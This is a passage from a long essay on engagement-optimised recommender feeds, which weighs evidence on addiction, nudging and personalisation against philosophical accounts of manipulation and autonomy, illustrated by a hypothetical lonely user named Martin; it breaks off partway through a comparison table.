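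Ranking posts by people's stated preferences can have its own drawbacks. Milli and colleagues worked out which ten of roughly twenty tweets each person would have seen under such a ranking. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement-ranked feed, but mainly because fewer came from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Kim's participants, by contrast, chose a politically mixed feed for their fictional readers. Both studies used small pools of posts, so it isn't clear which result would hold on a real platform.

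Kleinberg and colleagues assume that people's real preferences are the ones they hold on reflection, but the plans people make on reflection can be too strict. Someone who resolves to watch only lectures may be ashamed of liking comedy, and she may be happier on the evenings when she fails. Berlin warned about governments that claim to act for people's higher selves, and his warning applies to research models too. Measuring the viewer's welfare won't settle whether her desires about her own desires should decide which preferences count, because that is partly a question about autonomy.

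Stated preferences are unreliable, but that doesn't make clicks reliable. The two go wrong for different reasons, which is why the time limits are useful evidence. People gave up money for a limit and then kept it for 12 weeks, which is hard to explain only by a wish to give respectable answers.

### Is heavy use an addiction?

Economists and clinicians use "addiction" differently. Allcott and his co-authors define it as habit formation combined with self-control problems, and by that definition their experiment found a good deal of it. Clinicians usually look for a cluster of symptoms, such as cravings, withdrawal and continued use despite serious harm. The DSM-5, the main diagnostic manual in American psychiatry, recognises gambling disorder but not social media addiction. The psychiatrist Marc Potenza told Psychiatric Times (2026) that clinicians could diagnose problematic use under the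 broader heading of "other specified disorders due to addictive behaviors".

The dispute reached a Los Angeles court in early 2026. Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist who testified for the plaintiffs, argues that compulsive use affects the brain's reward circuitry in ways similar to drug addiction (Fortune, 2026). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, distinguished clinical addiction from "problematic use" (PBS, *Instagram chief says he does not believe people can get clinically addicted*). In March the jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. Both companies said they would appeal.

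Mosseri had an obvious interest in the distinction, but independent researchers draw it too. According to the Taipei Times (2026), Ofir Turel, who studies information systems, and the clinical psychologist Jessica Schleider both told reporters that social media can be harmful but resisted calling it addictive. Most of the evidence on the brain is correlational, so it can't show whether heavy use changes the brain or people with certain brains use social media more. The psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), thinks "addiction" may be the right word only for the small number of people who can't stop despite serious damage to their lives.

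Estimates of how many people are affected depend heavily on the definition. In the time-limit experiment, 41% of participants said they often or always experienced at least one sign of more severe addiction. Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think* reports that Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 1,204 American adults about Instagram and concluded that habit, not addiction, explains most people's excessive use. Ahene's *Most Instagram users overestimate their addiction to social media, study finds* reports that they put the share at risk at 2% and say even that may be too high, because news coverage encourages people to see themselves as addicts.

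An addiction rate of 2% is compatible with self-control problems causing about a third of use. Many people eat more biscuits than they mean to without having an eating disorder. The case against treating clicks as preferences relies only on self-control problems, so it doesn't depend on whether they count as addiction. Some features increase viewing time without making these problems worse. Allcott and colleagues suggest asking whether users would choose a feature in advance. A better search tool might lead a user to set aside more time for videos tomorrow, while autoplay might make the same user want to set a limit. Both would increase viewing time, and the researchers say that too few studies have tried to distinguish between the two effects.

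## What can be said for engineering behaviour?

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems explain about a third of the time people spend on their apps, so people may be content with much of the rest. Defenders of behavioural optimisation also argue that nobody escapes influence, that well-planned influence improves people's lives, and that critics who want to change feeds are trying to steer people too.

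### Skinner: control is everywhere, so plan it

Skinner made his case most fully in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), which argues that everything people do is caused by their genes and by what their surroundings have rewarded or punished. If parents refuse to influence a child, playmates, advertisers and accidents still shape the child, who is therefore not set free. On this view, the only real choice is between planned and unplanned control, and planners can at least check their results and correct their mistakes.

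Skinner also explained why people resist this conclusion. They notice threats and punishments and rebel against them, but they rarely object to control through rewards. A government meets less protest when it raises money through a lottery than through a tax. Skinner saw both a danger and an opportunity in this, since people are slow to defend themselves against control they enjoy. His safeguard was to make the designers live under their own arrangements. The engineers who run a feed may well use it themselves, but their employer also profits from everyone else's viewing, which weakens the safeguard.

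Skinner's argument uses "control" too broadly, for everything from the weather to a prison guard. Control in that sense is certainly unavoidable, but that doesn't show whether a particular case of it, such as one person deliberately controlling another, is acceptable.

Planned influence also differs morally from unplanned influence. A child's playmates, teachers and grandparents pull in different directions, so the child can draw on one to resist another. A company that runs thousands of tests to optimise the same objective pulls all its users towards that objective, and if they find a way to resist, the company can use the next round of tests to overcome it.

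The claim that every action has a cause doesn't help Skinner either. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023) describes philosophical theories on which people can act autonomously even in a fully determined world, for instance by acting on motives they recognise as their own or by responding to good reasons. On these theories it still matters what causes an action. If one person stops watching because a friend reminds her about the tap and another stops because the app has crashed, both have responded to their surroundings, but only the first has responded to a reason.

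Skinner's argument does dispose of one excuse. A company can't defend its feed by claiming that it leaves people alone.

### Thaler and Sunstein: better choices by people's own lights

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue from a much weaker premise than Skinner's, namely that choice architecture is unavoidable. In *Nudge* (2008) they imagine a woman who runs school cafeterias and discovers that the order of the dishes changes what pupils eat. She could arrange the food to make the pupils best off, arrange it at random, or try to match what they would have chosen anyway. She could also favour the suppliers who pay the biggest bribes, or maximise profits.

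Arranging the food at random would give pupils at some schools worse diets than others for no reason. The cafeteria can't simply match what pupils would have chosen anyway, because their choices depend on the arrangement. Thaler and Sunstein therefore recommend arranging the food for the pupils' benefit while leaving every dish available. They call this libertarian paternalism. It is libertarian because people keep all their options, and paternalist because it aims to make them better off, as they themselves would judge it.

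This is a good argument for a well-meaning cafeteria manager, but a company that tunes its feed for advertising revenue has chosen the last option on her list, maximising profit. Having to put the food somewhere doesn't justify putting it wherever it earns most. Profit and benefit may coincide, and a company can offer evidence that they do. But it can't infer this from the fact that choice architecture is unavoidable, because that is equally true for a manager who takes bribes.

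Some critics object even to the public-spirited version. In a review of Sunstein's book *Why Nudge?* in The New York Review of Books, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron described a world of nudges in which anyone who orders a soda gets a medium cup unless they specifically ask for a large one. He worried about dignity, by which he meant a person's sense of her own worth as someone who makes choices. In a passage quoted by The New Republic, he wished that someone would help him choose better instead of exploiting his thoughtlessness, even for his own good. This complaint concerns how the seller treats the customer, so it still applies if she is later glad that she drank less sugar.

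In *Waldron, Sunstein, and nudge paternalism*, a reply on the blog In Due Course, the philosopher Joseph Heath says we should abandon this picture of choice. In his book *Enlightenment 2.0*, he argues that people reason well only with a great deal of help from their surroundings. If so, making someone a better chooser and giving her better surroundings are often the same thing. A student can think better, for example, by leaving her phone in another room while she works.

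Heath's reply works well for surroundings that help people think, but much less well for surroundings that rely on people not thinking, as autoplay does when a tired viewer lets the next episode start.

There is also some evidence that nudges can work without being secret. The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that telling people about a nudge doesn't make them less susceptible to it, but that they are more susceptible if they already wanted the option it favours. If so, a nudger could be open about the method without losing much of its effect, which would meet part of Waldron's complaint. Nudges would also be better at helping people do what they want than at making them do what they don't. This is only partly reassuring for recommenders, because a system with an influence incentive could first change what people want.

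### How well do nudges work?

Thaler and Sunstein's case depends on benefits, so it matters how large they are. The most-quoted estimate of nudging's effect comes from a 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues. According to *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, the meta-analysis combined more than 440 results from over 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. An effect of that size would move a typical person above about two-thirds of people who had not been nudged.

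But journals prefer positive results, and a small study gets a statistically significant result only if its estimate happens to be large, so published studies tend to exaggerate effects. Two groups reanalysed the same data to correct for this. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) found no remaining evidence of an effect. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) used a different method and found a corrected average effect of −0.01, with a standard error of 0.02, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

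Later work has not supported the original figure. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, summarises a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million participants. The average effect was small and positive before correction, and statistically indistinguishable from zero afterwards. The researchers also found no conditions under which nudges reliably succeed, perhaps because most of the meta-analyses were of poor quality.

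Some nudges can work even if the average effect is zero. *Meaningless Means #2*, a post on the psychology blog Data Colada (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022), argues that such averages mix valid tests with invalid ones and combine results that nobody can sensibly compare. If half of all nudges had an effect of 0.4 and the other half had none, the average of 0.2 would be wrong for every nudge. *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions*, a review by Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), similarly argues that the same nudge can be highly effective in some conditions and useless in others.

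Some evidence also avoids publication bias. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the full trial records of two American "nudge units", teams that test such methods for governments. Across trials that reached more than 20 million people, nudges improved outcomes by about 8% on average. If 50 people in 1,000 would have responded to an ordinary letter, about 54 would respond to the improved one. That gain is worthwhile given how little it costs to reword a letter, but it is much smaller than the transformation of human conduct that Skinner had in mind.

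These results make nudging look less promising and equally less threatening. But they are a poor guide to what platforms can do, because a government office usually tries one or two versions of a letter, while a large platform tests thousands of changes and keeps the best. A platform can also tailor each change to a user's data, which some philosophers regard as manipulation.

### Abundance: a film nobody can find is no use

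Netflix offers its American subscribers about 7,000 titles. Spending two minutes finding out about each would take more than 230 hours. A search box helps only people who already know what they want. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody can search for a news event they don't know has happened.

The argument from abundance is therefore also about negative liberty, which Berlin thought depended partly on how easy each possibility is to realise. Watching a documentary is barely a possibility when it is listed below thousands of others, so software that recommends it to the one person in a town who would love it expands what that person can do.

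Recommendations also carry information. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, ran an experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They randomised each user's recommendations and asked users what they expected of films they hadn't watched. Recommending a film increased viewing more than merely showing it did, and reduced uncertainty most for the films users knew least about.

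The best evidence that personalisation benefits people comes from retail. *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports an experiment in which Wayfair, an American furniture retailer, turned personalisation off for some of its customers. The experiment covered 9 million people and ran from January 2020 to December 2021. Compared with shoppers who saw a list of bestsellers, those who saw personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. Returns measure satisfaction much better than clicks do, because people rarely return furniture on impulse. Smaller and more specialised sellers also gained, because their products were 15% more likely to appear near the top of the rankings.

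Personalised rankings can benefit shoppers even when they also serve the retailer's interests. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* used an experiment at a large online retailer to infer what its algorithm optimised for. The algorithm gave some weight to profit, but personalised rankings still substantially increased consumer surplus, the value buyers get from their purchases beyond what they pay. That estimate relies on a model of how people search, whereas Wayfair's figures for returns are direct measurements.

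In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2021) studied 555,800 customers of the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba, some of whom received homepage recommendations that didn't use their personal data. The number of different products on the homepage fell from 4 million to around 280,000, according to CKGSB (2024), the Chinese business school where Sun now teaches. USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023) reports that, without personal data, the share of recommended products that customers clicked on was 75% lower and the value of purchases was 81% lower.

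The 81% figure covers only purchases through the homepage recommendations. *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a second paper on the experiment, reports that customers turned to the search bar instead. Spending through search rose by 6.4%, which made up for 52.8% of the money lost from the homepage. Since customers spent far more through search to begin with, these figures imply that total spending through the two channels fell by only about 5%. The test also lasted just seven hours, as Korganbekova and Zuber note, so it can't show how customers would have adapted over months.

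Netflix's researchers have found gains of roughly similar size. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) estimate that engagement would fall by 12% if Netflix recommended the same popular titles to everyone, and by 16% if it recommended titles at random. They decline to put a precise value on the benefit to users.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment, which measured the effect of improving a system that already worked well. It involved more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers and compared those whose recommender stayed frozen for 60 days in 2025 with those who received each new improvement. In the second group, viewing time was 0.37% higher, and the number of titles that people gave a thumbs-up was 0.57% higher. The typical title was no better liked, so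 people seem to have found more titles worth watching but also watched a few more that weren't. Viewing also shifted from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, though the most obscure ones gained almost nothing. All the researchers worked for Netflix, which would like to look good on its usual measures of success, but they also reported the less flattering results.

Together, these experiments support the claim that personalised selection is useful, at least in shops and film libraries. They can't justify a particular objective, because they compare personalised rankings with bestseller lists, random choices or older software. A critic of engagement-based feeds wants instead a filter with a different aim, such as showing people what they would have chosen for themselves the day before, and that filter would also solve the problem of abundance.

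Evidence from shops may not carry over to social media, either. A retailer bears some of the cost when a customer regrets buying a chair and returns it, but the woman with the dripping tap can't get her hour back, and the social media company has already sold the advertisements.

Recommendations can create new wants as well as help people find what they already want. When Alibaba stopped using personal data, its homepage showed customers more than four times as many groceries and furniture items as before. Customers then looked at 26% more of these products in search, which Yuan and colleagues take as a sign that the homepage had created new demand. A new interest can be welcome, but a company can't use demand it created as proof that it was only serving existing demand.

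### Consent: who are the critics to object?

Adults sign up for these services, use them daily and can delete them. Most would be annoyed if a stranger took their phone away for their own good. Defenders can add that critics also want to steer people. Someone who wants the feed to show fewer boat videos and more lectures still wants to engineer behaviour, but for a purpose that suits their own taste. New Yorkers who resented Mayor Michael Bloomberg's attempt to limit the size of sugary drinks might reasonably resent a limit on short videos. Many participants in Allcott's time-limit experiment did not want to change their phone use.

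This argument is strong against anyone who would remove a feature that other people knowingly enjoy, but few of its defenders would apply it in every case. Stray and colleagues discuss a user who asks for dieting videos and whose behaviour suggests an eating disorder. If research shows that such videos harm people with eating disorders, should the company refuse her request? Granting it may make her ill, but refusing it requires the company to diagnose her from her clicks without being asked, and to act on a guess that may be wrong.

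In most cases, however, critics can ask the company to let users make a choice that it currently makes for them, which overrides nobody. Apple did something similar when it required apps to ask before tracking people. Such a rule restricts companies and gives users more control. American platforms may object that arranging posts is a form of free speech, but a right to arrange posts doesn't show that users have agreed to the arrangement.

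Consent to a service also covers less than this defence requires. Someone who joins a video app agrees to watch videos, but she can hardly agree to thousands of experiments without knowing what they test or which version she is seeing. The students who would have paid to remove TikTok from their campus had all chosen to use it. Their choice was rational given that everyone else was there, but it would be odd to cite it as approval of the situation that forced it on them.

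### Technology that helps people keep to their own aims

The most attractive case for engineering behaviour is that it can serve people's own purposes. People have always arranged their surroundings to make themselves do things, by setting alarms, writing shopping lists and promising friends that they'll go running. In *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?*, Cosmos Institute, an organisation that trains technologists in philosophy, argues that tools such as software support self-rule when they strengthen people's ability to deliberate and act on their own judgement, and undermine it when they weaken that ability.

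On this view, Skinner's methods are harmless, or even liberating, when the right people use them. Fogg's glowing pill-bottle cap changes a patient's surroundings so that they take their pills more often, which the patient wants to do. The participants who set themselves time limits used software to enforce a decision they had made the day before. Bonicalzi and her co-authors suggest that a recommender for health advice might increase people's autonomy by bringing their actions closer to what they care about.

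One worry about such tools is that people lose abilities they no longer practise. A person who always picks from a list of suggestions still makes a choice, but seldom has to work out what the options are. Cosmos Institute compares this with autopilot, which has turned pilots into supervisors without making them forget how to fly. The loss matters more for some skills than for others. Few people regret that a machine now grinds their coffee, but deciding how to spend an evening is a larger part of running one's own life.

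A more practical objection is that the company's interests may conflict with the user's just when she needs help. Researchers, not a platform, designed the time limits in Allcott's experiment. A company that earns its money from advertising loses some of it when users spend less time on its platform, so it has a reason to make its own limits easy to dismiss or hard to find.

Asking users whether they feel in control won't reveal this. Stray and colleagues cite research in which controls that did nothing made users more satisfied, and other research in which users didn't notice controls that had large effects. It would be better to ask people in advance how they want to use an app, then check whether the tool brings them closer to that. If someone asks for half an hour a day and the app keeps her for an hour, it has failed her, even if she likes the settings page.

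## When does influence undermine autonomy?

Someone who tells an app she wants to spend half an hour on it and stays for an hour may just have changed her mind. Critics who think the app has undermined her autonomy need to explain what kind of influence undermines autonomy. Philosophers and legal scholars have given several answers, and applying them to one case makes it easier to see where they disagree.

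Suppose Martin has moved to a city where he knows hardly anyone. Most evenings he watches videos on an app for 20 minutes. When he is lonely, he scrolls more slowly and keeps checking for messages. The app's ranking model has learned that, at such times, clips of friends cooking and joking together will keep him watching for two hours, so it shows him those. Nobody at the company has noticed this, and nothing in the software is labelled "lonely". Martin can close the app whenever he likes. He has been meaning to ring his sister and try a Thursday choir, but he rarely gets round to either, and he wishes the clips pulled him in less.

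### Influence that Martin can't see

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Covertness separates manipulation from persuasion, which offers people reasons they can weigh, and from coercion, which leaves them only one sensible option. Both usually happen openly.

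In their example, a doctor who advertises on a health website is unlikely to manipulate anyone. But a psychiatrist would be manipulating people if the advertisements appeared only to those thought to be depressed, and only at the times of day when they felt worst. Companies may already be able to do something like this. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported that, according to internal Facebook documents, the company could tell when teenagers felt stressed, anxious or like failures. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements.

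Martin's feed resembles the psychiatrist's advertisements in most respects. It influences him through his loneliness, and although he knows that the company wants him to keep watching, he can't easily find out why these clips appear on these evenings. But no person chose the timing of his clips, as the psychiatrist did with the advertisements. On a strict reading, the definition of manipulation doesn't cover his feed until someone at the company discovers the pattern and decides to keep it, so a company could avoid the charge by deliberately not looking for such patterns.

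According to Susser and colleagues, manipulation harms autonomy by leading people towards ends they haven't chosen and by making them act for reasons that aren't their own. The harm lies in how the decision came about, so it remains even when the outcome is good. They would see some harm in a feed that secretly steered Martin towards the choir, though they accept that a large enough benefit can outweigh that harm.

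In their 2019 reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock object that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. For example, a colleague might flatter Martin into going to the choir on an evening when he already planned to go. The method is underhand, but Martin is still following his own plans. If Klenk and Hancock are right, proving that a feed manipulates people doesn't prove that it reduces their autonomy, and researchers would have to test for that separately.

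Hiddenness also seems to be only part of the problem. Suppose the company adds a label saying "You often watch clips like this when you're on your own". Telling people about a nudge doesn't seem to weaken its effect, and if the same is true of feeds, Martin may read the label and watch for two hours anyway. Susser and colleagues reply that people need more than a notice; they need to understand who is influencing them, how and why. But Martin could understand all of that and still spend his evenings the same way, even though their definition would no longer apply.

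### A nudge that keeps adjusting

*'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2016) focuses on how the influence works. A speed hump is a simple nudge, since drivers can still go over it fast if they don't mind the jolt. It is also blunt, because it slows down ambulances as well as reckless drivers. Google Maps nudges drivers by using live data about the car and the traffic to suggest a route. If a driver ignores a suggested turn, it suggests a new route from the car's current position. Yeung uses the term "hypernudge" for nudges like this, which are continuously updated and personalised using data.

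The data from a hypernudge have three uses. The feed adjusts to what Martin is doing tonight, the company keeps the record and can use it for other purposes, and patterns in data from millions of other people change what the feed shows him. A single change to a feed can affect all its users at once, whereas a speed hump affects one or two cars at a time.

Yeung doubts that users' consent makes this acceptable. By one estimate, reading every privacy policy a person comes across online would take 244 hours a year. Companies also collect data hoping to find uses for it later, so they can't describe those uses when they ask for permission. Even valid consent to data collection wouldn't be consent to deception, because people have a separate right not to be deceived.

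Yeung rejects the view, held by many liberal thinkers, that users' informed consent is enough to justify a company's influence over them. People who accept constant, tailored influence in return for convenience may gradually lose the ability to shape their own lives, and Yeung compares their consent to that of a compulsive gambler. Casinos also study their customers closely and give them what they seem to want.

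Martin's feed is a hypernudge, and Yeung would find it troubling even if Martin had agreed to it. Yeung describes companies as deliberately exploiting people's weaknesses, but the feed constantly adjusts whether or not anyone at the company knows that Martin is lonely.

Google Maps is also a hypernudge, yet most drivers are glad to have it. The important difference seems to be that drivers choose their destination, while the company chose the goal of Martin's feed. If so, the objection is to the goal, and the technique matters because it makes the company more effective at achieving it. Yeung calls hypernudges "extraordinarily powerful" but doesn't measure their power, and the experiments on political feeds mostly found modest effects or none. The comparison with gambling also fits some people much better than others, since self-control problems varied widely in the time-limit experiment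 by Allcott and colleagues.

### Harm that nobody planned

In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) considers and rejects three candidates for who might intend what happens to Martin: the company, an employee, and the algorithm. Philosophers disagree about whether companies can have intentions, and firms control their public statements too tightly for outsiders to infer much from them. Every employee may be able to say truthfully that they never planned this result. Whether software can intend anything is even more controversial than whether companies can.

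Pepp and colleagues, in a proposal Graff discusses, avoid the problem by asking why the influence occurs. On their view, something can count as manipulation only if it is there partly because it tends to affect people in that way. Graff imagines a woman whose feed shows her friends' parties until she feels insecure about staying at home. If another friend then invites her to a concert, her mood may make her accept too readily, but the friend would have invited her anyway. An advertisement for the concert, by contrast, appears at that moment because people in her state tend to click on it. Similarly, Martin sees the cooking clips because they keep people watching who behave as he does when he is lonely.

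Graff thinks this is an improvement but objects that usually nobody can explain why a neural network produced a particular result. That seems too pessimistic. We can know that training favoured whatever increased viewing time without following every calculation, and the company could compare what its model shows Martin on different evenings.

In later work, Klenk treats manipulation as a form of carelessness, in which someone tries to influence people without caring whether they see good reasons for what they do. This fits Martin's case well, because the company is trying to keep him watching and its objective doesn't depend on whether he has a good reason to watch. The company can be careless in this sense without knowing anything about his loneliness. But the idea may cover too much, including a friend who puts on loud music to cheer Martin up and is unlikely to check whether he sees good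 reasons to be cheerful.

Graff leaves open whether Martin's feed manipulates him. Graff argues that influence is wrong if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained, unless something outweighs the wrong. The argument is about negligence, although the title refers to a right. If a housing company neglects a building and it collapses on the tenants, the company has wronged them whether or not it intended the collapse. Exposing people to asbestos is also wrong, even if a particular person never develops cancer.

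Graff sets two conditions for autonomy, both of which people can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The first is that people can act for reasons that actually count in favour of what they are doing. Someone who votes on the basis of a false news story isn't acting for such a reason. The second is that their decisions fit their wider commitments and plans. Suppose the woman in Graff's example has a good reason to go to the concert, but had decided to spend her evenings learning French. One concert does little harm, but if her feed tempts her out every time she feels insecure, she may never learn French, even though each evening out was reasonable in itself.

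Martin's case depends mainly on the second condition. The clips are pleasant, and a lonely man has some reason to watch them. But in Graff's terms, the feed is exploiting a passing mood (it would be inducing the mood if it had made him lonely). The mood makes some reasons seem more pressing than others, so he keeps choosing the clips over the phone call and the choir. The label wouldn't solve this, because knowing why he sees the clips doesn't make them fit his plans. The company can predict that some users' plans will suffer, even without knowing about the choir, because it knows that its system can detect moods and will use them whenever that increases viewing time.

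It is less clear how large the risk has to be. Graff objects only to influence that is likely to leave people substantially less autonomous than they would otherwise be, but gives examples rather than measurements. Without the app, Martin might have spent the same evenings watching television. Graff replies that feeds target individual weaknesses in a way that everyday life doesn't. This is a reason to expect a difference, but it doesn't show how big the difference is.

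The second condition also offers less protection to people who have no plans that the feed could disrupt, and they may be the people whose attention it holds most easily. Graff suggests that social media can also weaken people's ability to form plans and keep to them, partly by lowering their self-esteem. If so, people without plans are at risk too, but Graff acknowledges that the evidence on self-esteem is inconclusive.

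### Wanting not to want it

Martin wishes he felt less drawn to the clips. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt considered such wishes crucial to whether a person acts freely. He distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting to watch another clip, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. His best-known example is an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that craving. When the addict gives in, he is like a bystander to the forces that move him. In Frankfurt's view, people make a desire their own by identifying with it, and they act freely when they act on desires they identify with.

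In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) uses this theory to argue that recommender systems make it harder for people to be their authentic selves. The systems learn mainly from behaviour, which is a poor guide to second-order desires because, as Sen noted, one act can have many motives. If someone stops at a video for twelve seconds, he gets more videos like it, even if he thinks they are a waste of time or stopped only because his wife was talking to him.

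On this view, the feed frustrates Martin's second-order desires because it keeps serving a desire he would rather not have. Another user with the same log may have decided that cheerful strangers are a good way to get through a first winter in a new city, and Brown would have no such complaint about that user's feed. What the two men want should plausibly make a difference, but if it does, nobody can tell from the logs alone which users a feed is failing.

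Brown goes further and says that these systems pull people away from their second-order desires by design. This argument also needs the premise that the things people wish they didn't want tend to hold their attention better, because a system that merely can't detect second-order desires might serve them as often as it frustrates them. Brown cites the time-limit experiment, which supports this premise for many users but not for all. Some behaviour does reveal second-order desires, such as setting a time limit and perhaps clicking "not interested", which weighs heavily against a post in X's ranking formula. So part of the problem is which behaviour companies choose to count.

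A more serious difficulty is that a feed might also change people's second-order desires. After a year of such evenings, Martin might stop wishing he went out more and be content to stay in. His desires would then be in harmony, so nothing would be wrong according to Frankfurt's theory. Bonicalzi and colleagues note that theories that consider only whether a person's motives fit together have trouble with manipulation for this reason. Graff mentions the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who willingly puts her husband's wishes before her own because she was brought up to do so.

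This is why Graff also requires people to be able to respond to good reasons. But then someone has to decide which reasons are good, and Berlin's warning about people who claim to know what others "really" want applies again. Graff's condition allows a milder standard, which is what people would want after thinking rationally. Even then, outsiders would have to guess what Martin would conclude.

Brown also argues that recommendations can help people understand themselves, a benefit the other critics mostly overlook. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. Similarly, Martin might notice all the clips of kitchens full of friends and realise how lonely he has become. But if the clips appeared only because they were popular in his neighbourhood, he would be wrong to treat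 them as evidence about himself. Brown therefore thinks such discoveries are much more reliable when systems explain their recommendations.

### Can't he just stop?

Popular critics often make a stronger claim, which is that users have lost control. White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, reconstructs their argument as follows:

1. Some things capture people's attention automatically.
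2. People can't prevent this from happening.
3. Apps and targeted content are designed to capture attention in this way.
4. Losing control of one's attention over a long period is harmful.

The conclusion is that these technologies harm people by making them lose control of their attention. White agrees that the technologies can be harmful but rejects this explanation.

White's first objection comes from psychology. The argument assumes that attention is either "top-down", directed by a person's goals, or "bottom-up", seized by something striking, such as a flash of light. More recent research has found that past experience, mood and motivation also affect what people notice, so apps can't simply override their users' minds. People also get better at ignoring familiar distractions. In 1994, when banner advertisements first appeared, people clicked on 44% of those they saw, but they now click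 on fewer than 1%, according to figures White takes from Tim Hwang's book *Subprime Attention Crisis*.

The second objection is that targeted advertising often fails. In a 2009 study, about 8% of internet users accounted for 85% of clicks on advertisements. A 2013 study of more than a million customers found that online advertisements had little or no effect on people aged 20 to 40. White argues that technology with such poor results can hardly be controlling people.

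The evidence on advertising doesn't tell us much about Martin. Both studies are old, and people mostly try to ignore advertisements, whereas Martin opens the app to watch videos. A click rate measures how often an advertisement draws people away from what they were doing, not how long a feed can keep them watching.

The psychology is more relevant, but it doesn't show that people are in control. White describes an experiment in which participants unknowingly learned to associate a colour with winning money. Later, the colour slowed them down when it appeared, even though it had nothing to do with their task. It didn't distract them by being flashy, which counts against the simple picture, but they hadn't chosen to be distracted either. If cheerful clips have often made Martin's lonely evenings easier, they may draw his attention in a similar way.

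White is right that Martin isn't helpless. Most participants in the time-limit experiment set limits and kept them, which they could hardly have done if apps controlled them. White also points out that the critics' position is inconsistent. People are quick to judge a parent who stares at a phone and ignores a child, but the parent isn't to blame if nobody can control their attention.

However, few of the accounts discussed here depend on Martin being unable to stop. Susser and colleagues object to hidden influence, Graff to a risk that a company could have avoided, and Brown to a system that serves desires people wish they didn't have. These objections can all apply to someone who can close the app. Yeung accepts that a hypernudge doesn't force anyone, although the comparison with compulsive gamblers suggests a loss of control. White's argument matters most for Graff, because if feeds have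 only a weak influence, they pose little risk to autonomy. White still thinks feeds do harm, partly because simple scores such as likes can displace richer values, and partly because effects too small to notice in one person can add up across a population.

### Novels, friends and bakers

An account that condemns Martin's feed may also condemn much that seems harmless. Secrecy, tailoring and scale are the obvious ways to distinguish the feed from a baker who puts warm bread in the window, but none is enough by itself. Novelists use techniques that readers seldom notice, and a cliffhanger can keep a lonely person up until two in the morning. Friends tailor what they say to one person's moods, and a billboard campaign can reach millions.

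The novel and the billboard are fairly easy to distinguish from the feed if we consider tailoring and weakness together. A novel is the same for every reader, doesn't change when Martin is lonely, and comes to an end. Susser and colleagues similarly contrast traditional advertisements, which people see as they pass by, with digital ones, which can appear when someone is most likely to give in. They also suggest that manipulation may be a matter of degree, in which case ordinary advertising could be slightly manipulative and Martin's feed much more so.

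Friends are harder to distinguish from the feed because they also respond to a person's weaknesses. Bonicalzi and colleagues ask whether recommendations are just an online form of word of mouth. Suppose a friend can tell that Martin is low and brings round a film, and Martin again doesn't ring his sister. The friend has used Martin's mood to change his plans, perhaps without saying so. But a good friend would try something else if these visits were making Martin lonelier, whereas a system trained only on viewing time would continue for as long as he kept watching.

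Some friends do behave like the feed, and an account of when influence undermines autonomy should count their behaviour as wrong too. Graff adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Noggle, in which a man has decided, after long thought, to give his limited charity money to the World Wildlife Fund. An acquaintance who knows this describes starving children in vivid detail so that he will give to them instead. The cause is good, but the acquaintance is using a surge of feeling to override a considered decision. A friend who rang Martin only when he was lonely, because he was most willing to lend money then, would be behaving even worse.

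The baker is the most difficult case. The bread is in the window because the sight and smell of it tempt hungry people, so it meets the condition that Pepp and colleagues set. But hunger is a good reason to eat, and bread satisfies it, whereas loneliness is a reason to seek company, which two hours of watching strangers cook may not provide. If Martin feels better afterwards, his feed is more like the bakery than critics tend to admit, but if he feels lonelier, it has used his loneliness without relieving it. The company could find out by asking him the next morning.

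### Three versions of Martin's evening

On all these accounts, someone who is free to leave a feed can still have a complaint against it, and the fact that Martin keeps watching doesn't prove that the influence is acceptable. The accounts differ when the details of the case change. In the first two versions below, Martin still wishes the clips had less of a pull on him, but in the third he doesn't.

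| Account | Nobody at the company has noticed the pattern | The company has noticed, and Martin fully understands it too | The company has noticed and keeps quiet, but Martin is glad of his evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | Not manipulation, because nobody intends it | Not manipulation, because nothing is hidden | Manipulation |
| Yeung | Troubling | Troubling, even if he consents | Troubling |
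| Klenk | Manipulation, if the company doesn't care whether he sees good reasons to watch | The same | The same |
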